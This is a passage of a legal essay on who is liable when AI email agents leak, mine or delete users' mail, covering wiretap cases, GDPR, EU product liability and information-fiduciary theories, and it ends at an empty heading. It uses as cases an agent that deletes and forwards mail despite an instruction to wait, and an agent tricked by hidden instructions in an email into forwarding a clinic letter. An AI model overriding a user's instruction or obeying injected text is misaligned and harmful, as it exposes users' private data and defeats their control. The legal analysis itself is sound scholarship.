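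Most of the recent cases about AI assistants rely on wiretap law. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows someone to intercept a conversation if one party consents. The 1967 California Invasion of Privacy Act generally requires everyone's consent. Under both laws, it matters whether the AI company is more like a tape recorder used by one party or a third party listening in.

Eliza Taylor phoned Domino's to order a pizza and, she alleges, spoke to an AI system run by ConverseNow. ConverseNow argued that it was just an extension of Domino's. The judge let the case go ahead because the company was plausibly able to use the calls for its own purposes, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). Some of the evidence came from ConverseNow's own website and privacy policy, which described a "self-learning system" fed by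 millions of conversations a month. A court had applied the same "capability" test to Google's call-centre software in *Ambriz v. Google*. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Raising New Questions of Fraud and Privacy Liability* (2026) reports that contract terms reserving a right to use the data were enough for that case to proceed.

In the Otter case, the plaintiffs also alleged that the company actually used their conversations. Otter argued that it only provided a service at the direction of the account holder or meeting host. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the court let the wiretap claims proceed because the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own products. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes this as a finding that Otter was an eavesdropper, but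 the judge decided only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

To defeat these wiretap claims, a provider wants to argue that it acts for its customer, follows the customer's directions and has no purposes of its own. That comes close to describing a legal agent, and OpenAI's advertising already calls dots "an extension of you". A user's lawyer could quote the provider's argument in a later case about loyalty. A provider that insisted on its independence would avoid that problem but look more like an eavesdropper.

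Not every court treats improving a product as eavesdropping. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (2026), a patient sued over an AI tool that analysed calls to her dentist. Kathryn Cahoy, another defence lawyer, reports that a federal court in Illinois rejected the claim because the Wiretap Act exempts communication services acting in the ordinary course of business. The tool's maker also used the calls to refine its AI, but the court considered this "at minimum incidental" to the service. An AI agent's provider could make the same argument about training on users' mail, but it would first have to show that it was a communication service. Both sides in *Lisota* accepted that the tool's maker was one. The provider would find it harder to argue that selling advertisements based on a user's medical letters was incidental to answering them.

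The provider's other defence is that the user consented. This defence has not ended *Calhoun v. Google*, a long-running case about data from the Chrome browser. *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in June a federal judge let wiretap and privacy claims proceed because Google hadn't yet shown that users had agreed to the collection.

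Email is harder to fit into these laws than phone calls because a wiretap claim usually requires the company to have captured the message in transit. An AI agent that searches old mail for a letter from an oncologist probably isn't intercepting anything. A product that monitors notifications as messages arrive, as Jason Aten said Muse did on his Mac, comes closer to intercepting them. So a user who has given an AI agent access to their phone may have a stronger wiretap claim than one who has connected only a mailbox.

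A user who wins a wiretap claim can recover $5,000 per violation under California law without proving financial loss, and the federal statute can allow $10,000 or more for each victim. A court can also order the company to stop. It is less clear whether users can recover what the company earned from their data. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Google's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) addressed six claims that Google wanted dismissed. One was in quasi-contract, a common way to recover unjust profits, and it isn't among the surviving claims reported by Mealey's.

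### The AI agent that goes too far

In the last case, the AI agent deletes and forwards mail despite an instruction to wait. No outsider interferes and the provider gains nothing, so fraud, wiretap law and most of the FTC's past cases are little help. The user has to rely mainly on contract and negligence claims.

This time it should be fairly easy to show that something went wrong, because the instruction was clear and the provider could have blocked unapproved deletions with ordinary code. But OpenAI's terms make users responsible for what their dots do, and its lawyers would also ask why the user had granted permission to delete mail at all. "I told it to wait" is a good answer, though it would be weaker from someone like Matt Robb, who had selected "always allow". In many states, a court reduces damages by the user's share of the fault.

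The loss may also be small. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in its bin for 30 days, so a user who notices in time may lose only an afternoon restoring them. If the messages are permanently gone, courts disagree about whether digital files count as property, which matters because the economic loss rule doesn't bar claims for damaged property. OpenAI's contract also excludes liability for lost data.

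A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it can be to value messages sent to the wrong person. Clifford Chance reports that Marathon Engineering dismissed a scientist, Lindsay Waninger, at a remote meeting in February 2025. Her former colleagues kept talking after she left the call, and one hoped her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". The AI notetaker Fireflies recorded this and sent her the transcript. She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026.

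Her employer might well feel betrayed by the software. But to claim its losses from Fireflies, it would have to argue that it deserved compensation because the truth came out, and explain why nobody had turned off automatic sharing, a precaution Clifford Chance recommends. A user whose AI agent sent an innocent but private letter to the wrong person would have a more sympathetic case, but would face the same question about settings.

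The mail host only carried out valid requests, as in the outsider's trick. A model developer separate from the provider might owe the user something if the model had a known tendency to ignore instructions and the developer hadn't warned the provider. The user would have trouble proving this without the developer's internal tests.

### When the user runs the software

Summer Yue's inbox raises a further difficulty, because people who run OpenClaw themselves take on most of the blame along with the provider's role.

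The volunteers who publish the software usually promise nothing, because open-source licences generally disclaim every warranty. A court is also unlikely to decide that people who gave away code owed a duty of care to everyone who connected it to a mailbox. The model developer has a contract with the user, but it is usually written for software developers, who are expected to know what they are building. If the user rents a ready-made installation from a hosting company, that company looks more like a provider and could owe a provider's duties.

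Self-hosting does reduce the risk that companies will mine a user's email, because the model developer may be the only AI company that receives any of it. If the developer promised not to train on that email and then did, the user could sue for breach of contract or complain to the FTC. Self-hosting is therefore a reasonable choice for people who worry mainly about what companies do with their email. If they worry more about hidden instructions or deleted messages, the main effect of self-hosting is to remove the company they could have sued.

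The user may also be liable to other people. If OpenClaw forwards a friend's letter to a stranger and the friend sues the user in California, AB 316 bars the user from arguing in defense that the software caused the harm on its own.

### Controllers and processors in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it divide responsibility between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, following the controller's instructions, and must keep the data confidential. A processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. These roles resemble those in agency law in some ways, but they don't depend on whether anyone agreed to be loyal.

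The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, guidance that Spain's data protection regulator published in February 2026, applies these roles to a company that arranges a trip for an employee. The company could give the job to an office assistant, a travel agency or an AI agent, and the AEPD says the basic analysis is the same each time. The company is the controller, and an outside travel agency or AI supplier is its processor. If the AI supplier retrains its model on the employee's data, it is using the data for its own purpose and needs a separate legal justification.

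The GDPR doesn't apply to a private individual who handles personal data for purely personal or household purposes, so a person who connects an AI agent to family mail isn't normally a controller. The regulation still applies to companies that provide the tools for such use. The agent's provider decides how long to keep the data, what to remember and how to protect it, so it is probably a controller for at least those decisions. A freelancer who uses the same product for clients' mail is also a controller and needs a processor agreement with the provider.

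The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report in January 2026 that lists uncertainty about these roles as one of the new risks. The ICO also warns that companies may define their purposes so broadly that an AI agent can do almost anything, and that AI agents may use more data than a task needs. It says organisations remain responsible for the AI agents they develop, deploy or integrate. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the report isn't formal guidance, so a user can't treat it as a ruling on Muse or dots.

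When an outsider tricks the agent, the provider has to show that its security was appropriate. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that a controller can't escape liability merely because a hacker caused the damage, and that a well-founded fear of misuse can itself count as damage. The provider must also report a serious leak to the regulator, normally within 72 hours, and tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. This is close to a human assistant's duty to admit mistakes. Accidentally deleting messages can also count as a data breach, so the same rules can cover the third case.

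*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, is the most important development so far on the mining of users' inboxes. The commission is the lead EU regulator for many of the largest technology companies. On December 4, 2026, it announced that, after it intervened, several companies had dropped plans to train their models on private messages reached through AI agents and similar tools. In its view, such training seriously intrudes on the privacy of users and the people they write to, and breaches the GDPR.

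The Data Protection Commission didn't name the companies, fine anyone or issue a formal decision that a court could review. Its statement covers training but not advertising, and it doesn't apply in the UK or the United States. But the Commission did in a few weeks what an individual lawsuit might not have done in years, and it protected people who would never have found out that a company planned to use their letters.

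A European claimant seeking compensation must show damage beyond the breach itself, but distress counts as damage and doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. The English Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), after an administrator had posted police officers' pension statements to old addresses. The officers didn't have to prove that anyone had opened the envelopes, but their fear of misuse had to be well founded. A London user whose clinic letter went to a stranger should therefore have a claim, though perhaps one too small to cover a lawyer's fees.

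It is hard to combine many small claims into one case in England. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of millions of iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked in secret. It held, under an earlier data protection statute, that each person had to show actual damage, not just a loss of control over their data. That requirement would be a serious problem for users whose inboxes were mined but who never noticed anything.

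### What will the new Product Liability Directive pay for?

A new EU directive makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even if they weren't careless. It applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including software that runs in the cloud. OpenAI brought dots to the European Economic Area a week earlier, on December 2, so it might argue that older laws govern the launch version. A substantial update would probably count as a new product.

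The directive helps users most when an AI agent deletes too much. It entitles individuals to compensation for destroyed or corrupted data, including the cost of restoring it. A user who lost ten years of family photographs could claim without proving in detail how the model went wrong, because courts can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The provider can't use its terms to exclude or cap this liability, and the model developer may also be liable as the maker of a component.

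The directive may not cover an ordinary mailbox, because it excludes data that people use for work, even if they also use it privately. There may also be nothing to pay if the user can restore everything from the bin for free.

A leaked letter generally falls outside the directive, because invasions of privacy and purely financial losses don't trigger liability on their own. A user who develops a medically recognised psychological illness because of the leak may be an exception, since the directive treats that as personal injury. The directive also prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage, but this won't help most victims of prompt injection, since the directive doesn't cover their main loss. A user whose inbox is mined has no claim under the directive unless the mining causes an injury or destroys data.

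The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. In Europe, too, an OpenClaw user who loses an inbox may therefore have no claim against its volunteer developers, though a company that sells a product built on OpenClaw wouldn't be exempt. The UK has kept its 1987 product liability law, and it isn't clear that this law covers software supplied online.

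### What about the people who wrote to the user?

An AI agent's memory may contain private information about people who, unlike the user, did not choose to install the agent. For example, if the user's sister mentions her divorce in an email, the agent may store her message.

American law gives people little protection when an agent only reads what they sent to its user. People who write to a friend generally take the risk that the friend will show the letter to someone else, and under the Stored Communications Act the friend's consent is enough for the mail host to hand it over. Their legal position is stronger if the agent's provider uses their words for its own purposes, especially if the words were spoken. Some plaintiffs in the Otter case had attended meetings without having an Otter account. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed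 in July against Granola, a notetaker that works without appearing in the meeting. The plaintiff had never used Granola or accepted its terms, and she quotes its website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there."

Unlike the user, a correspondent never agreed to the provider's terms, so the provider can't easily hold her to its arbitration clause, its limit on liability or its description of how it uses data. But she may have to disclose part of a secret to sue over its exposure. According to Clifford Chance, the Otter court required plaintiffs who claim that a conversation was confidential to give some detail about its substance, rather than just call it "private" or "sensitive".

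The provider may try to make the user responsible for getting consent. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) explains that Otter's privacy policy left its customers to get consent from "co-workers, friends or other third parties". The plaintiffs object that few participants would see that policy. OpenAI's terms similarly make users guarantee that they have the necessary permissions for what they enter. Such terms may give the provider an argument against the user, but they aren't the sister's consent.

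Users can themselves be liable to these people, and the risk is greatest with phone calls. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* explains that some states let one participant authorise a recording while others require everyone's consent, and it recommends asking everyone. California has a separate rule for calls that involve a mobile or cordless phone. Saladrigas and colleagues, discussing an AI system that answers restaurants' phones, point out that this rule applies whether or not the call is confidential. The state's supreme court held in 2021 that the rule binds the people on the call as well as outsiders. If an AI agent recorded twenty calls for a user in California without telling the callers, the user could in theory face claims of $100,000. A short announcement at the start of each call would remove most of that risk.

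For written messages, the user's risk depends mostly on what they had already promised. A therapist who connects an AI agent to a mailbox of patients' letters, or an employee who connects one to a mailbox covered by a confidentiality agreement, may breach a duty as soon as the provider's software reads the mail. In the United States, someone who receives a friend's news usually has no such duty. English courts can protect private information shared between friends, so a user in England might be liable if their AI agent circulated a friend's diagnosis.

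Under the GDPR, the sister has rights against the provider if it acts as a controller. She can ask what it holds about her, object to some uses and sometimes have the data erased. The provider should normally tell people when it collects their data from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. The Data Protection Commission thinks such people are likely to know nothing about the AI agent, in which case they won't know they have these rights. The sister usually has no GDPR claim against her brother for private use of the mail, because of the household exemption. He would probably lose that exemption if he used the mail for his business or published her letter online.

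### The human assistant and the AI agent compared

The table assumes that neither the employer nor the user validly consented to what happened. The human column describes US law.

| Case | Human assistant | AI agent in the United States | AI agent in the EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider tricks it into sending a clinic letter | The assistant owes care, must report the mistake and pays for proven loss if a careful assistant would have checked. | The provider, and perhaps the model developer, may be liable in negligence. Embarrassment alone usually isn't enough, but Californians may be able to claim a fixed sum. | The provider must show that its security was appropriate and report serious leaks. Users can claim for distress, but the new EU directive doesn't cover the leak itself. |
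| Private mail is used for someone else's profit | The assistant breaches loyalty and confidentiality. The employer can claim the profit, seek an injunction and recover some pay without proving a loss. | The provider may breach consumer, contract or wiretap law. The user must first find out. Fixed damages or an FTC order are possible, but recovering profits is uncertain. | Regulators can stop the use, and Ireland's has done so for training on private messages. Users must show damage to get money. |
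| It deletes or forwards mail despite an instruction to wait | The assistant has exceeded their authority, must report it and pays for loss that the employer couldn't have avoided. | The provider may be liable in contract or negligence, but its terms and the user's own settings weaken the claim. Someone who runs OpenClaw may have nobody to sue. | Data protection law can apply. The new EU directive can cover the cost of restoring private data, but not work data, and it exempts non-commercial open-source software. |

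## Would treating AI companies as information fiduciaries protect the user?

Most claims a user can bring under American law today depend on a broken promise, a careless act or a wiretap. Since 2014, Yale law professor Jack Balkin has argued for a duty that depends on none of these. He would treat companies that hold personal data as information fiduciaries, which would owe loyalty, care and confidentiality to the people the data concerns, even if the companies had never agreed to be anyone's legal agent. Balkin had companies like Facebook and Google in mind, and most of the debate has been about social media. Some of the main objections to his proposal are weaker when the company runs an AI agent that answers a user's mail. But the version he proposed for social media would let a provider do things that a human assistant couldn't.

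### Balkin's proposal

Patients tell a doctor things they wouldn't tell a neighbour, and they usually can't judge whether the treatment is right. The law bars doctors, lawyers and accountants from using what they learn against the people they serve, even if no contract forbids it. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), Balkin argues that people now have to trust online companies in much the same way. Without a fiduciary duty, such a company can use a customer's secrets against them unless it has promised not to, and it can often change that promise.

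Balkin also uses the comparison to argue that legislators could restrict information fiduciaries without violating the First Amendment. An American company might claim a free-speech right to pass on information it holds, much as a stranger who hears a secret in the street can usually repeat it. A lawyer has no such right over a client's secrets, because the client revealed them within a relationship of trust, and Balkin applies the same reasoning to information fiduciaries.

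*Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* (2018) describes the three duties of an information fiduciary. Care and confidentiality require companies to keep data secure and to share it only with others who accept the same duties. Loyalty forbids companies to profit at their users' expense and requires them to avoid conflicts of interest that would tempt them to do so. At a minimum, they may not "act like con artists" by winning people's trust and then betraying it for gain.

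Balkin applies these duties to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. About 300,000 Facebook users logged in to a personality quiz made by the data scientist Aleksandr Kogan, which gave him data on them and their friends, an estimated 87 million people. Kogan was working for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that used the data to target advertisements by psychological profile. Balkin argues that Facebook failed in all three duties because it didn't vet its partners properly, didn't bind them to protect the data, and let them manipulate its users for profit. A user who connects a mailbox to an AI agent similarly exposes their friends' data.

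The duties would still be lighter than a doctor's. "Facebook is not your doctor or lawyer," Balkin writes, and the law should fit a company's duties to its business and to what consumers reasonably expect. Collecting data and showing targeted advertisements wouldn't in itself breach a free social network's duty, but manipulating users would. Balkin defines manipulation as exploiting someone's emotional weaknesses and lack of knowledge for one's own benefit, in a way that leaves them worse off. Muse keeps notes on which prompts work on its user. A late-evening nudge to finish a tax return wouldn't meet Balkin's definition, but a nudge to buy the $100 plan might, if Muse timed it for when the user was too tired to think about it.

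### A duty of loyalty for privacy law

Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, keep a duty of loyalty but don't insist on the full set of fiduciary duties. Those duties can be very demanding and could make it expensive for companies to collect and use data at scale. Legislators could write a substantive but less demanding duty. They could also decide whether the strictest version should cover every company that collects data or only the most powerful.

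Their basic rule is that a company may not design its products or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it. The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty* (2022) summarises some narrower accompanying rules, under which companies should personalise their services without discriminating against vulnerable groups, keep governments and other outsiders away from users' data, and avoid designs that take advantage of people's limitations.

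In practice, Richards and Hartzog's rule differs from Balkin's approach mainly in its emphasis on design. Suppose a provider designed an "always allow" permission, like the one Matt Robb gave Muse, to take advantage of people's impatience. The design itself could count as disloyal under their rule, even if nobody had misused any data.

### Khan and Pozen's objections

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) agree with Balkin that the biggest platforms need stronger regulation, but they doubt that fiduciary law can provide it.

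Their best-known objection is that Facebook's directors already had to serve its shareholders under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies register. Addictive content, divisive content and weak privacy were all good for the business. If the company put its users first, it would earn less, and its directors might have to break their duty to shareholders to honour the one to users. If shareholders came first, it wasn't clear what a duty to users would achieve.

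Balkin replies in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that his model is "fully consistent" with managers' duties to shareholders. Tuch explains why in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021). Directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, while the company itself would owe the new duties to users, so neither would owe fiduciary duties to both shareholders and users. Delaware companies may pursue only lawful business, and directors who knowingly ignore the company's legal obligations breach their own duty, even if doing so raises profits. Goldman Sachs manages more than $1 trillion for customers to whom it owes fiduciary duties, and Tuch finds no court or bank suggesting that its directors' duties weaken the duties it owes those customers.

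Tuch seems right about this. Khan and Pozen reported that Balkin had come to assume that directors' duties would need to be curtailed. If he did, he conceded more than he had to. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* goes further and argues that Delaware law may already require directors to ensure that the company's use of personal data is lawful and sustainable. But directors would owe that duty to the company, so it wouldn't give users a claim.

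The objection about business models is harder to answer. A company that makes its money from targeted advertising has a reason to collect as much data as it can, and Khan and Pozen doubt that such a company can be loyal to users whose interests conflict so badly with its source of income. Balkin accepts the "perpetual conflict of interest" but thinks the law can limit it, as it limits how other fiduciaries make money from their clients. In *How to Regulate and Not Regulate Social Media*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he predicts that even modest duties would force companies to change their business models. Tuch adds that self-interest is often the reason for imposing fiduciary duties, and that it may be good if strict duties cut off some of a company's income.

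But Balkin also wants to allow targeted advertising. A court would then have to distinguish loyal from disloyal targeting at a company that earns money from both, and Balkin gives the court little more than the definition of manipulation to work with.

Critics also complain that loyalty is vague. *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, Hartzog and Richards's reply to their critics, lists this as the most frequent complaint. Khan and Pozen expect a "watered-down version" of fiduciary duty. Some critics fear a heavy burden, while others expect only empty paperwork. Balkin sees flexibility as an advantage because a broad standard can adapt to new technology. For doubtful cases, he and Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, propose a bargain in which companies that accept the duties are exempt from state regulation. Users could lose from that bargain because, depending on how Congress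 wrote it, they might no longer be able to sue a participating provider under California's wiretap and privacy laws, which offer fixed damages.

Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, give an example of a vague duty that became more precise. In an 1830 case about Harvard College, a court set out the "prudent man" standard for trustees, which favoured regular income over speculation. Many states have since adopted a modern version that draws on portfolio theory. The example is encouraging, but the change took more than 150 years.

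Finally, Khan and Pozen fear that the fiduciary idea encourages "an enervating complacency" about the platforms' power, so that lawmakers give up on stronger measures such as breaking companies up. Balkin replies that fiduciary duties and competition law can each do things the other can't. Even if there were twelve Facebooks, each would still have reasons to misuse its users' data. Khan and Pozen may be right about how politicians would behave, but this is a reason to pursue other reforms as well and doesn't show that the duty would fail to help users.

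Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar who had earlier suggested a similar approach, complains on the TeachPrivacy blog that Khan and Pozen took the idea "far too literally". He wanted privacy law to adapt concepts from fiduciary law, not to apply fiduciary law directly.

### Attempts to legislate

In 2019 no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary under the common law, according to the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, which recommended using the idea as a model for statutes. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and more than a dozen other Democrats had already introduced such a bill, the Data Care Act, in December 2018. Pozen wrote in *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019) that the bill "would inscribe Balkin's scholarship in the U.S. Code".

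Under the bill, online services would have had to secure identifying data, tell users promptly about breaches involving sensitive data, and share data only with companies that accepted the same duties by contract. The duty of loyalty was much narrower than a human assistant's. A company would have breached it only if it used data to benefit itself at a user's expense and that use either caused foreseeable and material physical or financial harm or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. The FTC and state attorneys general would have enforced the law, and the bill gave users no right to sue.

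The Data Care Act lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and a 2021 version lapsed too.

The New York Privacy Act of 2019 would have gone further, requiring companies to act in consumers' best interests, ranking that duty above any duty to shareholders and letting consumers sue. It didn't pass, and neither did a later bill from the 2021–22 session.

Benthall and Shekman also count the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 among the bills that drew on fiduciary principles. Its first part was titled "Duty of Loyalty" but consisted mainly of specific rules, such as a ban on collecting more data than a company needs. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it. None of these bills protects a user today, though newer drafts such as the AI AGENT Act address AI agents directly.

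The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 imposes something close to a fiduciary duty on data intermediaries, a small group of companies that help people share or control their personal data. Benthall and Shekman explain that these companies must act in people's best interests, use the data only for the intermediary service, and not base the price on how much customers use their other services. A similar pricing rule for AI agents could stop a provider from charging less to people who also use its shop. But a company whose software answers mail probably isn't a data intermediary under the Act.

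### What changes when the company runs an AI agent?

Balkin's argument for lighter duties depends on what social networks do. In his 2014 article, he wrote that the law should match a company's duties to the services it provides and the dependence it encourages. By that standard, the provider of an AI agent should owe its users stronger duties than Facebook does. Facebook's users mostly read and post for themselves, while Muse and dots take instructions, open private letters and act in the user's name. People also don't expect someone who handles their mail to use it for advertising. An AI agent is more naturally compared to a human assistant, and Marks's approach, which bases duties on the trust a company invites, supports the same conclusion.

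Individual instructions also make it clearer what loyalty requires. It is hard to know what would be best for someone scrolling through a feed, but if a user asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight that lands before noon, a court can compare the flight the agent booked with the alternatives. A vaguer instruction, such as "Keep my inbox under control", makes disloyalty harder to judge, but courts already have to judge human assistants who worked under instructions like that.

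Subscriptions only partly answer the business-model objection. Dots come with paid plans, which give OpenAI a reason to keep its users happy. But Muse has a free tier, and Meta earns most of its money from advertising. A paid AI agent can also collect commissions from shops and hotels. Balkin warns that a subscription service may still gather data and use it for other purposes, and he would apply the fiduciary model whether or not users pay.

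Divided loyalty also remains a problem, less because of shareholders than because one provider may serve both sides of a negotiation. Benthall and Shekman point to the duty of impartiality in trust law, which lets a trustee balance the interests of several beneficiaries as long as favouritism or self-interest doesn't influence the balance. That rule would suit OpenAI better than undivided loyalty, but each user would get less loyalty than from an assistant of their own.

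A loyal AI agent would not reduce the worry about corporate power, because it would still run on the computers of a company that holds the user's mail, contacts and memories. The more useful those memories become, the harder it is for the user to leave. Balkin's 2020 proposal offers a partial remedy. To keep their broad immunity for what users post, platforms would have to accept fiduciary duties, let regulators inspect their algorithms, and let other applications work with their services if those applications accepted the same duties. The last condition could help users when a platform wants to keep out their AI agents, as Amazon wants to keep out Perplexity's.

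### Duties that come from design

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, makes a narrower claim than Balkin, about AI assistants that people use over weeks or months. Lange starts from the company's discretion over how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users can't check whether the company's decisions serve them. But discretion alone doesn't create a fiduciary duty, since employers have it over their staff without being their fiduciaries. The company must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest, and Lange argues that it can do this through design. An assistant that seems attentive and concerned encourages people to rely on it, regardless of the terms of service.

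The strength of the undertaking depends on what the company built the assistant for, how much it encourages people to disclose, and how long it expects them to keep using it. An AI agent that has handled someone's mail for six months would easily qualify, while one that bought a single train ticket might not. The duties fall on whichever company controls the relevant decision, so a provider and a separate model developer could each owe some of them.

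The duty of loyalty forbids the company to put its own interests ahead of the user's when it designs the assistant. According to Lange, a conflict of interest is a breach even if it does no harm, much as a secret commission is for a human assistant. The company must remove the conflict if it can. Otherwise it must keep the conflict from influencing its decisions, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design how the assistant treats users. If that doesn't work, it must stop the activity. Keeping the conflict out of decisions may be harder for AI companies than for financial advisers, because an adviser's commission is separate from the advice, while an AI company may train its model to increase the same engagement that earns it money.

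The duty of care includes looking for harm that users can't see. Candour requires the company to give notice before important changes, such as to the model or its memory. Good faith limits the company's reasons for making them. Suppose a company announces that its assistant will now push back more often because that is better for people, even though it expects to lose business. Lange thinks this can still be a breach, because users signed up for a different assistant and never authorised the company to decide what was good for them. The same objection would apply to an update that stopped an AI agent from answering work email after 9 p.m. for the user's own good.

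Lange's approach suits AI agents better than Balkin's social media version, mainly because it treats the provider's conflict of interest as a wrong in itself. But Lange offers it as an ethical argument about how companies should organise themselves, not as a legal remedy for individual users. It also doesn't necessarily cover models that people run on their own machines, so it may not help OpenClaw users.

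Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes "fiduciary design" for conversational AI, arguing that a company that makes its software behave like a trusted adviser should accept an adviser's responsibilities. Erickson answers the objection that software is only a tool, like a hammer, by arguing that conversational AI differs from most tools because it acts as an adviser in many areas of life. In any case, the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy the software rather than on the software itself. The software would have to disclose conflicts of interest, such as payments from payday lenders to a platform that advises on small-business loans. It could refuse to answer if a conflict were bad enough, and it could ask about privacy preferences at the start of each conversation. The company would have to protect the data against accidental leaks.

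Disclosure works less well when software acts for users than when it only talks to them. A warning at the top of a message can reach a reader before they decide on a loan, but an AI agent may book a hotel before the user reads any warning. Erickson's focus on human-like behaviour also poorly suits programs that handle mail. A program with no name or personality that silently sorts, forwards and deletes letters has as much power over its user as a chatty one, so its access is a better basis for the duty than its manner.

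### Would the status stop a provider from mining the inbox?

Fiduciary status would help the user most when the provider mines their inbox. An information fiduciary would owe its duties "regardless of what their privacy policies say", as Balkin puts it, so a clause about improving services wouldn't settle whether the mining was allowed. The user also wouldn't have to prove that the provider had agreed to be their legal agent. How much protection they got would depend on the version of the duty. The table assumes that a provider picks advertisements based on a letter from the user's clinic, without the user's informed consent.

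| Version of the duty | What makes the use disloyal | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Human assistant under the Restatement | Using confidential information for one's own or an outsider's purposes | Breach, even without harm |
| Balkin's duties for social media | Manipulating users or betraying their trust for gain | Uncertain, since targeted advertising is acceptable in principle |
| Data Care Act of 2018 | A benefit at the user's expense, plus material harm or a highly offensive surprise | Probably a breach if users didn't expect it |
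| Richards and Hartzog | Processing data against the user's best interests | Probably a breach |
| Lange | Letting commercial interests shape decisions at the user's expense | Breach, even without harm, but with no legal remedy |

Training a model on the user's mail is harder to judge than advertising, because the user may notice no loss and may even get a better product. A human assistant who used an employer's letters this way could not rely on that as a defence, but under the Data Care Act it could be a complete defence unless the practice was unexpected and highly offensive. A provider could make the practice less unexpected by announcing it in the terms, so the bill could have restored some of the clickwrap agreement's former effect.

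Balkin's rule that duties follow the data would add protection for people who connect other apps. OpenAI disclaims responsibility for what most connected apps do with the data they receive. If it were an information fiduciary, it would have to make sure the companies behind those apps accepted the same duties before sending them any data.

The user's correspondents might also benefit, because Balkin's 2020 version covers anyone whose data a company collects in the course of its business. If the user's sister writes to the user about her divorce, the provider would owe her duties too. It couldn't be equally loyal to both of them if they were arguing over their mother's will. But it could keep the sister's secrets from outsiders and avoid exploiting them, which is probably as much loyalty as a correspondent can expect.

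Balkin also hopes courts would require the government to get a warrant before obtaining data from an information fiduciary. A federal appeals court already requires one for the contents of stored email, so the change could matter more for the notes and memories an AI agent builds up about its user.

But fiduciary status alone wouldn't show users what happens on the provider's servers. The inspections Balkin proposes and the records of design decisions Lange recommends would help regulators find out. Users who did find out might still have trouble suing in federal court. In *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that two retirees could not sue over the alleged mismanagement of their pension plan by its fiduciaries, because the retirees' monthly payments would stay the same whether they won or lost. A provider could make a similar argument against a user who couldn't point to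 a loss. A legislature that wanted users to enforce the duty would do better to let them sue in state court and claim the provider's profits.

### Would it help when an outsider tricks the AI agent?

If an AI agent forwards a letter from the user's clinic because of hidden instructions in an email, a duty of loyalty adds very little protection. The provider gains nothing, and its interests don't conflict with the user's here, since both would prefer the attack to fail. The relevant duty is the duty of care, which negligence law can already supply.

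A court applying Balkin's duty of confidentiality would probably treat an attack as a question of security, because his main example is a company that chose to share data with its partners. Read literally, the duty is stricter. A company may not disclose data to anyone who hasn't accepted the same duties, and the stranger hasn't, so the provider would be liable for every successful attack, however careful it had been.

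Information fiduciary status could still make some claims easier. A duty independent of the contract might help a user avoid the economic loss rule, and the Data Care Act would have required prompt notice of a breach involving sensitive data. Neither would make embarrassment count as a financial loss or help the model distinguish a letter from an instruction.

Lange's duty to look for hidden harm might protect the user more. Each user sees one ordinary-looking email, but a provider could notice the same hidden sentence arriving in thousands of mailboxes and block it. The provider would have to scan people's mail more closely, and Lange acknowledges that this duty also gives the company power over its users. Spam filters already scan mail for a similar purpose, and most people accept them. The duty of loyalty would matter here after all, because it would forbid the provider to use what it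 found for anything except protecting the user.

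## How could loyalty duties for AI agents be made binding, by statute or by contract?

The duties that Balkin and Lange propose don't bind any provider yet. Congress could impose them by statute, or providers could accept them in their contracts.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, or AI AGENT Act. It would require large online platforms to admit outside AI agents and require those agents to serve their users. As one reason for the second requirement, Warner's office argues in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) that an AI agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards "must behave in a fiduciary-like manner".

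### Did Warner introduce the bill?

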